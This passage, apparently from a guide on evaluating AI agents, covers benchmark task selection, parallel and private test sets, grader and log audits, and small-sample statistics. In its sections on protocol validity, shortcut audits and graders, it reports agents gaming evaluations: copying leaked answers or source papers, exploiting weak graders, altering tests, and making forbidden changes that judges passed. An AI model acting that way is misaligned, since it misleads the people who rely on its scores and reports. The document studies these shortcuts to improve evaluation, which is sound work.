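Benchmark authors often keep the tasks that current models fail, because a benchmark that every model passes can't distinguish between them. This selection lowers the score. When Asgari and colleagues had language models pick the tasks that looked hardest in SWE-bench Verified, agents solved 47.0% of them, compared with 72.6% of randomly chosen tasks.

The effect is largest for the model the authors used for screening. Suppose a model passes each of 100 tasks half the time, and the authors run it once and keep the 50 or so tasks it failed. Its score on this set is zero by construction, but it would pass about half the tasks on a second run. Another equally capable model would also pass about half, and would seem far better if the authors compared its score with the screening run.

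Authors may also discard tasks that no model has solved, to make sure that a solution exists, but this raises the score. The checking agent in TASTE had this effect even with its list of hints. On older tasks of known quality, it rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid shop tasks.

Choosing tasks that a program can grade probably makes scores higher than they would be on real work. Such tasks have a definite right answer, and the agent can often check its work against it before finishing. A tactful letter to a client is harder for a program to grade. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, instead uses an automatic grader with a written rubric, and states that its scores only approximate an agent's real usefulness. However, program grading could also make scores too low, because a program that is too strict rejects good work.

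Making tasks self-contained, with all the necessary information in the instructions and files, usually raises the score too. In the hardening comparison by Keren and colleagues, agents did much worse when the customer was vaguer and the records more confusing, even though the required tool sequence stayed the same. METR's study of messiness also supports this. But an agent in a sealed container can't ask a colleague or look at how somebody did the job last year, so a self-contained test may be harder than the real job when an employee could quickly resolve the difficulty that way.

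If authors revise tasks after seeing models' results but investigate only the failures, scores will rise, because they will repair tasks that rejected correct work and miss tasks that accepted bad work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a more even-handed revision of a software benchmark. Its team reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that an automatic audit had flagged. The team also made the graders harder to cheat, which tends to lower scores. After changes this extensive, old and new scores are comparable only if the same model has run on both versions.

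### Parallel sets

An evaluator can check how far a score carries over by writing a parallel set, which means new tasks made to the same recipe, and running the same systems on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split any difference between the two scores into three parts. Written in accuracies, their formula is

A_old − A_new = (A_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − A_new),

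where A is the accuracy on a set and P is the accuracy over everything that the set's recipe could produce. The first part grows when developers tune their systems to the old set. The second is the difference between the two recipes, which are never quite identical. The third is luck in drawing the new tasks. Nobody can measure P directly, so a drop for a single system doesn't reveal which part caused it.

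Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures, so chance could explain about one point of its drop.

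The better systems lost slightly less accuracy than the weaker ones, which is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop. Tuning should have made the newest systems lose the most, since developers had had the most time to fit them to the old set. On ImageNet the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so a system with 80% fell to about 69% and one with 60% to about 46%. The ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Small differences in how people selected the pictures had shifted the results by more than ten points, even though the team was careful and had documented its instructions.

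Zhang and colleagues did more to show that GSM1k was no harder than GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

Even so, some later models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, and families such as Phi and Mistral did worse on them at nearly every model size. The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to lose more (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop like this shows that a model's GSM8K score was inflated, not that the model lacks the ability.

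*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) proposes that a new set counts as parallel to the original only if none of four statistical tests finds a difference between them. This standard is reasonable for sets of several hundred questions. With 20 tasks, the tests would detect only the largest differences, so passing them would be very weak evidence that the sets are parallel.

A better design is to write twice as many tasks as needed, split them at random and hide one half. This guarantees that both halves come from the same process, which is why Recht and colleagues wished ImageNet had been built this way. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to agents. Experts wrote 1,000 tasks that require several outside tools, such as a search engine and a database. The team published a random 500 and kept the rest private.

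Of 20 models, 19 scored higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 percentage points, and one scored 0.8 points lower. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of memorisation. They are right to be cautious, because at a pass rate of 70%, chance in how the tasks were split could alone produce a gap of five or six points, and if the public half were easier, nearly every model would do better on it. An easier public half would not as readily explain why the gap was larger for some companies' models than for others.

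Some other agent studies have found much larger drops, and others have found none. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that one agent fixed 43.20% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of newer ones under the same settings. Unfamiliar projects explain little of this drop, because the agent fixed only 22.96% of the new problems from projects already in SWE-bench Verified. But people had screened the older set for faulty tasks, and the ImageNet results show how much a difference in screening can matter.

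*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) has 41 task families in electrical engineering, each with a program that generates fresh cases. All three agents in its comparison did at least as well on the fresh cases as on the public ones. The strongest agents were close to full marks on both sets, which left little room for a difference. Generators suit small benchmarks because they can produce a parallel set with little extra work, but new cases from the same generator can't show how agents would do on tasks it wasn't designed to produce.

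Rankings seem to carry over to other tasks better than scores do. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the rankings of 24 entries on public and hidden tasks had a Kendall's τ of 0.88, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order on both. An evaluator with one parallel set of tasks therefore has better grounds for claiming that one agent beats another than for claiming that either would succeed 85% of the time.

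### What private test sets solve

Published tasks and solutions can end up in a model's training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only a task's identifier and fragments of its description, and found clear signs of leaked data for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified in every model it examined. A private set largely prevents this if it stays private. Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to AI companies' servers to test the companies' models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but held back a few finished ones in case the companies did.

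In July 2026, NIST launched a stricter arrangement, the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations contribute datasets that nobody else can access, and developers submit their models for testing. NIST provides the scoring and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with results from one model and three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in video.

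Hiding a benchmark's tasks does not fill the empty cells in its coverage grid. If the software firm hid all 20 of its tasks, it still wouldn't know how the agent handles incomplete instructions. Outsiders also can't check hidden tasks for mistakes, and developers who receive a score after every attempt can gradually tune their systems to tasks they have never seen. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks and measured the gap between published scores and how well models met users' needs. Making the test sets private narrowed this gap unevenly across benchmarks. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it fits the distinction between a leaked test and an unrepresentative one.

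According to NIST's *FAQs*, performance on the tests "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", because the programme still has little data and few tasks. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but even then it expects only that some generalisation "might be possible in some circumstances".

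## Checking that a pass required the skill being tested

Even when tasks are well chosen, a score supports a claim about a capability only if passing them required that capability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition "protocol validity". The protocol includes everything that connects a task to its score, such as the files the agent can read, the tools it can use and the rule for awarding marks.

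Suppose the evaluator of the invented benchmark checks the agent's 17 passes and finds three problems:

- In an office task, the agent moved a meeting to the wrong day. The grader checked only whether the meeting had moved, so it accepted wrong work.
- In a bug fix, the agent found the program's official repair online and copied it. The answer was already available.
- In a chart task, the agent never looked at the chart, because a file next to it contained the same figures. It passed by a route the author didn't intend.

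Whether a pass is invalid depends on what the evaluator claims it shows. Programmers look things up all the time, so the copied repair would be a fair pass if the claim were only that the agent can get a program working with internet access, but not if the claim were that it can repair a fault by itself. Shao and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary searches and file access can follow every benchmark rule and still invalidate the measurement.

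### Do-nothing agents and reference solutions

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, considered such an agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. It passed 38% of the tasks by returning empty responses, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The passes came from impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, but the grader checked only that the database was unchanged, so an empty response also passed. An evaluator could fix this by also requiring the agent to name the rule that forbids the change.

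Testing an agent with a trivial strategy exposes other flaws. On a few τ-bench tasks, the grader checked only whether the reply contained the right text, so an agent that recited the entire database would pass those too. For the invented benchmark, the trivial strategy might be to give the same answer to every chart question.

Next, a person should solve each task with only the instructions and files that the agent receives. This shows whether the task is possible and whether there is an easier way to pass it. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, included a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

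If nobody has time to solve every task, the evaluator can at least run each task's reference solution through the grader. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security rules, replays the benchmark's reference solution to each task. If that solution no longer passes, the researchers try to write another that obeys the rules.

One successful replay isn't enough when the result depends on the machine. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed the official solutions to 740 tasks that involve making programs faster. They ran each solution three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The solutions met their benchmark's standard in every run on 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The median solution in SWE-Perf shortened the running time by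 only 0.03%, so tiny fluctuations could decide whether an official solution met the standard.

### Wrong answers the grader should reject

The evaluator should also test the grader on answers known to be wrong. The evaluator can make some by introducing a plausible error into the reference solution, such as moving the meeting to the wrong day. Mistakes that real agents make are even better, because benchmark authors don't anticipate all of them.

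*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated a search for such mistakes in five coding benchmarks. For each pass, a language model compared the agent's work with the written task and wrote new tests for requirements that the work might violate. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second model agreed that the task required the behaviour. Of 4,487 passes, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of these tests. In one such pass, the task called for a smaller compressed file. The agent cut off part of the file, which made it unreadable, but the original tests checked only its length. Some of the new tests may require more than the task does, since models both wrote and reviewed them, but checking them against the reference solution at least rules out tests that no correct program could pass.

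Language models used as graders need the same check, even when their verdicts are consistent. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench and had a model judge each one twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own grader only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules. The judge passed at least ten of these, and a stronger judge passed six. When the stronger judge also received the airline's or shop's policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

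A very simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. However, it only works if someone can specify in advance whether a change is right, which a benchmark's authors can do but a company with real customers often can't. It also can't detect an agent that cancels the wrong booking when the customer is entitled to cancel a different one.

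According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, grades a change to a record from the request the agent sent, without checking the record afterwards. A well-formed request that the system fails to carry out would be a useful test of such a grader.

Using two graders helps to locate grading mistakes. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, a model judge and a set of checking programs agreed on 93.1% of outcomes. A person also labelled 120 of 3,759 runs from an earlier version of the tasks, in a sample that overrepresented runs on which the graders disagreed. Such a sample has to include some runs on which the graders agreed, because both can be wrong in the same way. Any estimate of the overall error rate then has to correct for the extra disagreements.

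### What run logs reveal

A run log contains the agent's instructions, its steps and the grader's decision. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail alone can't show how the agent got its result. They cite web agents that were supposed to research a question but found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers.

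An evaluator can read every log from a 20-task benchmark, or a random sample of logs from a larger one. If 30 randomly chosen passes show no problem, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of invalid passes.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding which inference to test with the logs, then confirming that the logs contain everything essential. The evaluator writes rules for recognising the relevant behaviour and compares the resulting labels with human judgements, preferably on logs not used to write the rules. Finally, the evaluator counts how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs, because a shortcut that agents tried only in failed runs did not raise the score.

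Logs also show where a score understates ability. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of METR's tasks, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%, and overly strict limits on numerical answers in CORE-Bench lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. Just installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%. Refusing a task also counts as failing it, even when the agent might have been able to do it.

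In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks to estimate how common such mistakes are. They found that 15.3% of the failing scores were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected valid work in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. They didn't examine any passing runs, so their figures can't show whether the benchmarks understate ability overall.

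Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. After they removed the faulty tasks, the share of tasks an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. Capable agents had therefore been failing for reasons unrelated to their ability, on the same benchmark where an agent that does nothing scored 38%.

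The rise is partly due to the search method, which started from tasks that almost every agent failed and applied its rules for identifying a faulty task only to failed runs. Deciding which tasks are faulty is also partly a matter of judgement. An earlier review by Amazon flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, but only 20 of these were among the 25. Two language models flagged 35 and 33 tasks and found nearly all of the 25, so they were useful for finding candidates, but they flagged too many other tasks to make the final decision.

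Kirgis and colleagues defend log analysis on the grounds that a benchmark should predict what an agent will do in practice. An agent that copied a leaked answer may have nothing to copy when it faces a new problem, so they reject the objection that only results matter and that an agent deserves its pass even if it found an unexpected shortcut. Another objection is that model judges make mistakes, which somebody then has to check. The reply is that looking for one particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. That seems right for many behaviours, but Im's judge missed nearly every forbidden change, so evaluators still need to compare judges' verdicts with human judgements.

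### Removing the suspected aid

If the logs suggest that something helped the agent improperly, the evaluator should remove it and run the task again. Shao and colleagues measure the effect as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In one of their cases, the task is to work out from data which variables cause which others. The data happened to list causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order scored 0.639 out of 1. Without the shortcut it scored 0.018, so G was 0.621.

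The researchers report G for five cases, with values ranging from 0.447 to 1.00. The highest value comes from an empty submission that received full marks. The values don't show how much shortcuts inflate scores on average, because these are cases for which a comparison was available, and the researchers built one of them, the case about causes, to test their method.

The lowest value, from a set of science questions, is also weaker evidence than the others. It is the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) minus the average score of the remaining runs (0.403). This seems to compare runs that found the paper with runs that didn't, which may have differed in other ways. Blocking the paper and rerunning the same agent several times would be a better test.

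### Errors found with a checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned many of these checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers outcome validity (a pass indicates success at the task), task validity (an agent can succeed if and only if it has the capability being tested), and how authors report their results. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Besides the problems with τ-bench, they measured the errors below, some of which are in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark they used as a case study.

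| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) | Test inputs varied too little | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Grader accepted some empty replies and irrelevant extra text | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | Grader credited attacks that had not happened | 33 points too high before repair |
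| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could alter the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
| OSWorld (browser tasks only) | Websites had changed since the authors wrote the grader | 28 points too low |

These figures are not directly comparable. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is what an agent could have scored by exploiting the flaw, not what any company's agent actually scored. The OSWorld figure comes from one agent on a section of 46 tasks, 13 of which no longer worked.

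### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues looked for shortcuts that agents had used in practice. They collected 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks and had a language model, by default GPT-5.5, examine the evidence from each to check whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A run did not count as misleading if the agent read a hidden file but made no use of it, or copied hidden answers but received no marks. The empty submission with full marks did count, even though the agent had done nothing to exploit the grader.

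Frontier Science and AutoLab had the highest rates. On Frontier Science, a test of scientific research questions, 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) had a positive finding, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, the figure was 24 of 36 (66.7%). The AutoLab figure counts tasks on which a shortcut existed, including some where the agent ignored it and did the work properly.

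No other benchmark exceeded the 21.7% found for SWE-bench Verified. That rate overstates how common shortcuts are there, because the researchers had preselected suspicious runs for it, as they had for four other benchmarks. Five sets of runs had no positive findings, and four of these came from internal test suites. An average over all 2,385 runs would mostly reflect Frontier Science, which supplied 331 of the 431 positive findings.

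The judge was fairly accurate where people checked it. On 53 Frontier Science runs, it was right about 29 of the 31 runs it flagged, but it missed nine of the 38 in which the agent had copied a source. The true rate on that benchmark may therefore be higher than 67%.

### Counting invalid passes

Three of the invented agent's 17 passes are invalid, which leaves 14 valid ones. The score is 14 out of 20, or 70%, if the evaluator counts the invalid passes as failures, and 14 out of 17, or about 82%, if the evaluator removes those three tasks.

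The agent demonstrated the skill on 70% of the 20 tasks, which is 82% of the tasks that gave a valid result. The 82% describes the whole set only if the agent would do about as well on repaired versions of the other three tasks, and nobody knows that yet.

The cause of each invalid pass can narrow down the score. The agent put the meeting on the wrong day, so that pass should become a failure. The copied repair and the unread chart don't show whether the agent could have completed those tasks without help. The evaluator should repair both tasks and run them again, which will give a final score of 14, 15 or 16 out of 20. Until then, the evaluator should report a range of 70% to 80%.

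Audits have used both treatments. Yao and colleagues counted invalid passes as failures, which was reasonable because each run had violated a requirement of its task. This lowered the overall score from 50.6% to 33.2%, whereas leaving those runs out would have given 40.2%. Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks because failing them was weak evidence about the agents. METR's time horizons also depend on how the evaluators count cheating.

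An evaluator comparing agents has to remove the same tasks for all of them. Suppose a second agent also passed 14 of the 17 sound tasks but failed the other three of the 20 without using a shortcut. It would score 70%. If the evaluator removed those three tasks only for the first agent, that agent would score 82% and seem better, although the two did equally well on the 17 tasks that gave a valid result for both.

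The evaluator should check the agent's three failures as carefully as its passes, because checking passes alone can only lower the score. If the grader had wrongly rejected one of the two failed builds, the range would rise to 75–85%.

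## Calculating uncertainty from few tasks

Even with perfect grading, a score from 20 tasks is uncertain, and the amount of uncertainty depends on what the evaluator wants the score to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally treats benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy as different quantities that need different error bars.

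Suppose the grader was right about all 20 of the invented agent's results, and the agent would always pass the same 17 tasks and fail the other three. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 85%. Its generalized accuracy, the average over similar tasks, is still very uncertain, because the agent might have failed one task or six in a different set of 20.

### The NIST study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues ran simulations and tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the usual way to calculate a standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This works for generalized accuracy, but for benchmark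 accuracy it gives intervals that are much too wide, because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty even though the questions are fixed.

On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could therefore have good evidence that one model beats another on these questions without enough evidence that it would also do so on similar ones.

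The study recommends generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the probability P that model i answers question j correctly follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = aᵢ + bⱼ,

where aᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is how easy the question is. The analyst estimates a separate a for each AI model, but assumes that the b values come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates how wide the curve is. The method is "mixed" because it combines these two kinds of effect. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), for example, uses a version with separate effects for models and questions and a bell curve for the 200 research papers that the models had to read.

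An ability of 1.73 gives an 85% chance of answering a question of medium difficulty correctly. The chance falls to 50% on a question that is 1.73 harder and rises to 97% on one that is 1.73 easier. Those two average about 73%, not 85%, so generalized accuracy has to be an average over the full range of difficulty rather than the chance at medium difficulty.

In the NIST study, mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods, with narrower intervals. They also estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

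The same analysis separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to check. When a question was repeated, the models were more consistent on the table problems than on the logical arguments, but their success varied more from one table problem to another.

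These gains depend on extra assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution. NIST notes that analysts can check some of them. Checking is easier when 22 models have answered the same questions than when one agent has attempted 20 tasks. With so few results, a wrong assumption could easily go unnoticed, so it makes sense to start with simpler intervals for a very small benchmark.

### Why the usual interval fails

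The most common 95% confidence interval for a pass rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For 17 passes out of 20, it gives 69.4% to 100.6%, which includes impossible values. For 20 out of 20 it gives 100% to 100%, as if 20 tasks had removed all doubt.

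The second problem is more serious. Suppose an agent's true success rate on such tasks is 95%. It will pass all 20 about 36% of the time, and the interval will then shrink to a single point at 100%, which excludes the true rate. Overall, the 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 64% of the time.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula by simulation. The simulation drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The researchers then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results,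 also performed poorly. Two other methods stayed close to 95% at every size.

The first is the Wilson interval. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is why it collapses at 100%. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates and keeps each one that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two ends gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

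with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The second is a Bayesian method. It starts by treating every true rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After s passes in n tasks, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s),

and the middle 95% of it is the interval. For 17 passes out of 20 the distribution is Beta(18, 4). Standard statistical software calculates both intervals in a line or two.

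| Result (invented example) | Usual interval | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 17 of 20 | 69–101% | 64–95% | 64–95% |
| A perfect score, 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |
| Bug fixes or office tools, 5 of 5 | 100–100% | 57–100% | 54–100% |
| Charts and screenshots, 4 of 5 | 45–115% | 38–96% | 36–96% |
| Multi-hour builds, 3 of 5 | 17–103% | 23–88% | 22–88% |

The two better methods give nearly the same intervals, but the intervals mean different things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. A Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the starting assumption. The Bayesian method can also answer other questions directly, such as how likely the true rate is to be above 80% after 17 passes out of 20 (about 63%). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust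 the Results* (2026), which presents a tool for small evaluations, uses confidence intervals but acknowledges that people often read them as if they were Bayesian.

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in their simulations from the same flat distribution that the Beta method assumes, which somewhat favours that method. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones and often did better. At a true rate of 95% with 20 tasks, the Wilson interval contains that rate about 92% of the time, which is slightly too low but far better than 64%.

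Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a number of questions above which the usual formula becomes safe, because that number depends on the data. They accept that the formula works well with thousands of independent questions, but they argue for abandoning it anyway because the alternatives are about as easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks.

### Comparing families and agents

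The results for single families are too imprecise to show much. The agent passed all five bug fixes and only three of the five builds, but this is weak evidence that it is better at repairing programs than at writing them. If chance alone had distributed the two failures among those ten tasks, both would have been in builds 22% of the time.

Two agents that attempted the same tasks should be compared task by task, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and then gives little evidence about which agent is better. Suppose one agent passes 17 of 20 tasks, and a second passes 14 of those 17 and no others. The agents differ on only three tasks. If they were equally good, either agent would be equally likely to be the one that passed each of those three, and the same agent would pass all three a quarter of the time. A lead of 15 percentage points on 20 tasks can therefore easily be luck.

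A lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the agents are equal, because the results on these three tasks are also compatible with a large real advantage for the first agent. To claim that two agents perform about equally, an evaluator has to show that the interval for the difference excludes any gap large enough to matter.

### The rule of three

The 3/n rule for repeated runs of one task also works for single runs of different tasks, provided the tasks are independent. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the highest f at which this chance is still 5%:

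(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1 − f) is approximately −f, so f ≈ 3/n. After 20 passes with no failures, this approximation gives a maximum failure rate of 15%, and the exact calculation gives 13.9%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of similar tasks, an evaluator needs it to pass about 300 different tasks without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470 tasks.

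The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 allows a failure rate of up to 16%, slightly more than the rule of three does, partly because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas a standard interval splits it between the two ends. An exact two-sided interval would replace the 3 with about 3.7.

Whether the tasks are independent matters more than this detail. If the agent always passed all the tasks in a family or failed them all, the 20 passes would amount to four independent results. The agent could then fail as many as 53% of families and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

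### Families, tasks and runs

Real families fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence. We can split the variance of a score (its squared standard error) into three parts. For F families with m tasks each and r runs per task, the variance of the average score is

V_f/F + V_t/(Fm) + V_r/(Fmr).

V_f measures how much success rates differ between families, V_t how much they differ between tasks in the same family, and V_r how much results differ between runs of the same task. The formula assumes that the families are a random sample of the possible families, which is rarely true of authored tasks.

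For the invented benchmark, assume V_f = 0.02, V_t = 0.06 and V_r = 0.0475. These add up to 0.1275, which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result with an 85% chance of success. With four families, five tasks in each and three runs per task, the variance of the mean score is 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.0008 = 0.0088, so the standard error is about 9.4 percentage points. The table shows what the evaluator would gain by doubling the number of families, tasks per family or runs per task.

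| Design (invented example) | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 families, 5 tasks each, 3 runs | 60 | 9.4 points |
| Twice as many runs per task | 120 | 9.2 points |
| Twice as many tasks per family | 120 | 8.3 points |
| Twice as many families | 120 | 6.6 points |

Extra runs help very little, because they reduce only the smallest of the three parts. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 8.9 points. Extra families reduce all three parts. If the claim is only about the 20 existing tasks, the families and tasks are fixed, so the first two parts disappear and the standard error with three runs is 2.8 points.

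With a single run of each task, the formula gives a standard error of 10.2 points, compared with 8.0 if all 20 tasks were independent. The Wilson interval of 64% to 95% assumes independence, so it should be about a quarter wider under these assumptions.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured two of these components, the variance between tasks and the variance between runs. It ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, five times each with two different prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval by only 14% for a typical model and 23% for the most variable model. In the much larger *L2-Bench* (2026), with 1,000 language-teaching tasks run three times each, differences between tasks similarly account for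 85% to 92% of the variance.

Zhou and colleagues also found that treating all the runs as independent tasks produced intervals about half the correct width for claims about new problems and about twice the correct width for claims about the 99 fixed problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking of 16 models were statistically indistinguishable. In the invented benchmark, treating the runs as independent tasks would give a standard error of 4.6 points, when the correct value is 9.4 for new tasks and 2.8 for the existing ones.

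These figures come from short programming problems, with the models' randomness set fairly low. The problems were mostly either easy or very hard for a given model. Repeated runs would help more on a benchmark where agents pass many tasks about half the time. Scores may also vary more between long agent runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports an expense task on which one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

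Cost can also justify repetition. Writing a new task is expensive, whereas running an old one again may be cheap. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per task as

R = √((run variance / task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)).

On their data, five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. If the same ratio of variances held for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where a run costs $10.80, five runs per task would be best when a task costs about $950 to write. The exact number of runs matters little because precision changes slowly near the optimum, but estimating the run variance requires at least two runs per task.

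An evaluator can estimate the components from a pilot study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) fits a mixed model to existing results, then calculates the variance a planned study would have with more items, prompts or repetitions. In its applications, one or two factors usually caused most of the variance, most often the choice of judge model. A benchmark graded by models may therefore need another term in the formula.

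The family component is the hardest to estimate because four families provide only four averages to compare. Evaluators commonly adjust the usual interval for clusters of related questions, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues the adjusted interval still failed on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate gave correct intervals at every size they tested. An evaluator with four families could use that model, or calculate the standard error for several plausible values of V_f and report the range.

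### Success at least once and success every time

Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how dependable an agent is. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing a task in each independent run. In five runs, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of passing at least once, but only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing every time. Evaluators call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best, while an airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers would care about pass^5.

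With n runs of a task and c successes, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator calculates them for each task and averages over tasks. If the agent passes a task in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. The true value could still be 33%, because eight successes in ten runs don't determine the success rate precisely.

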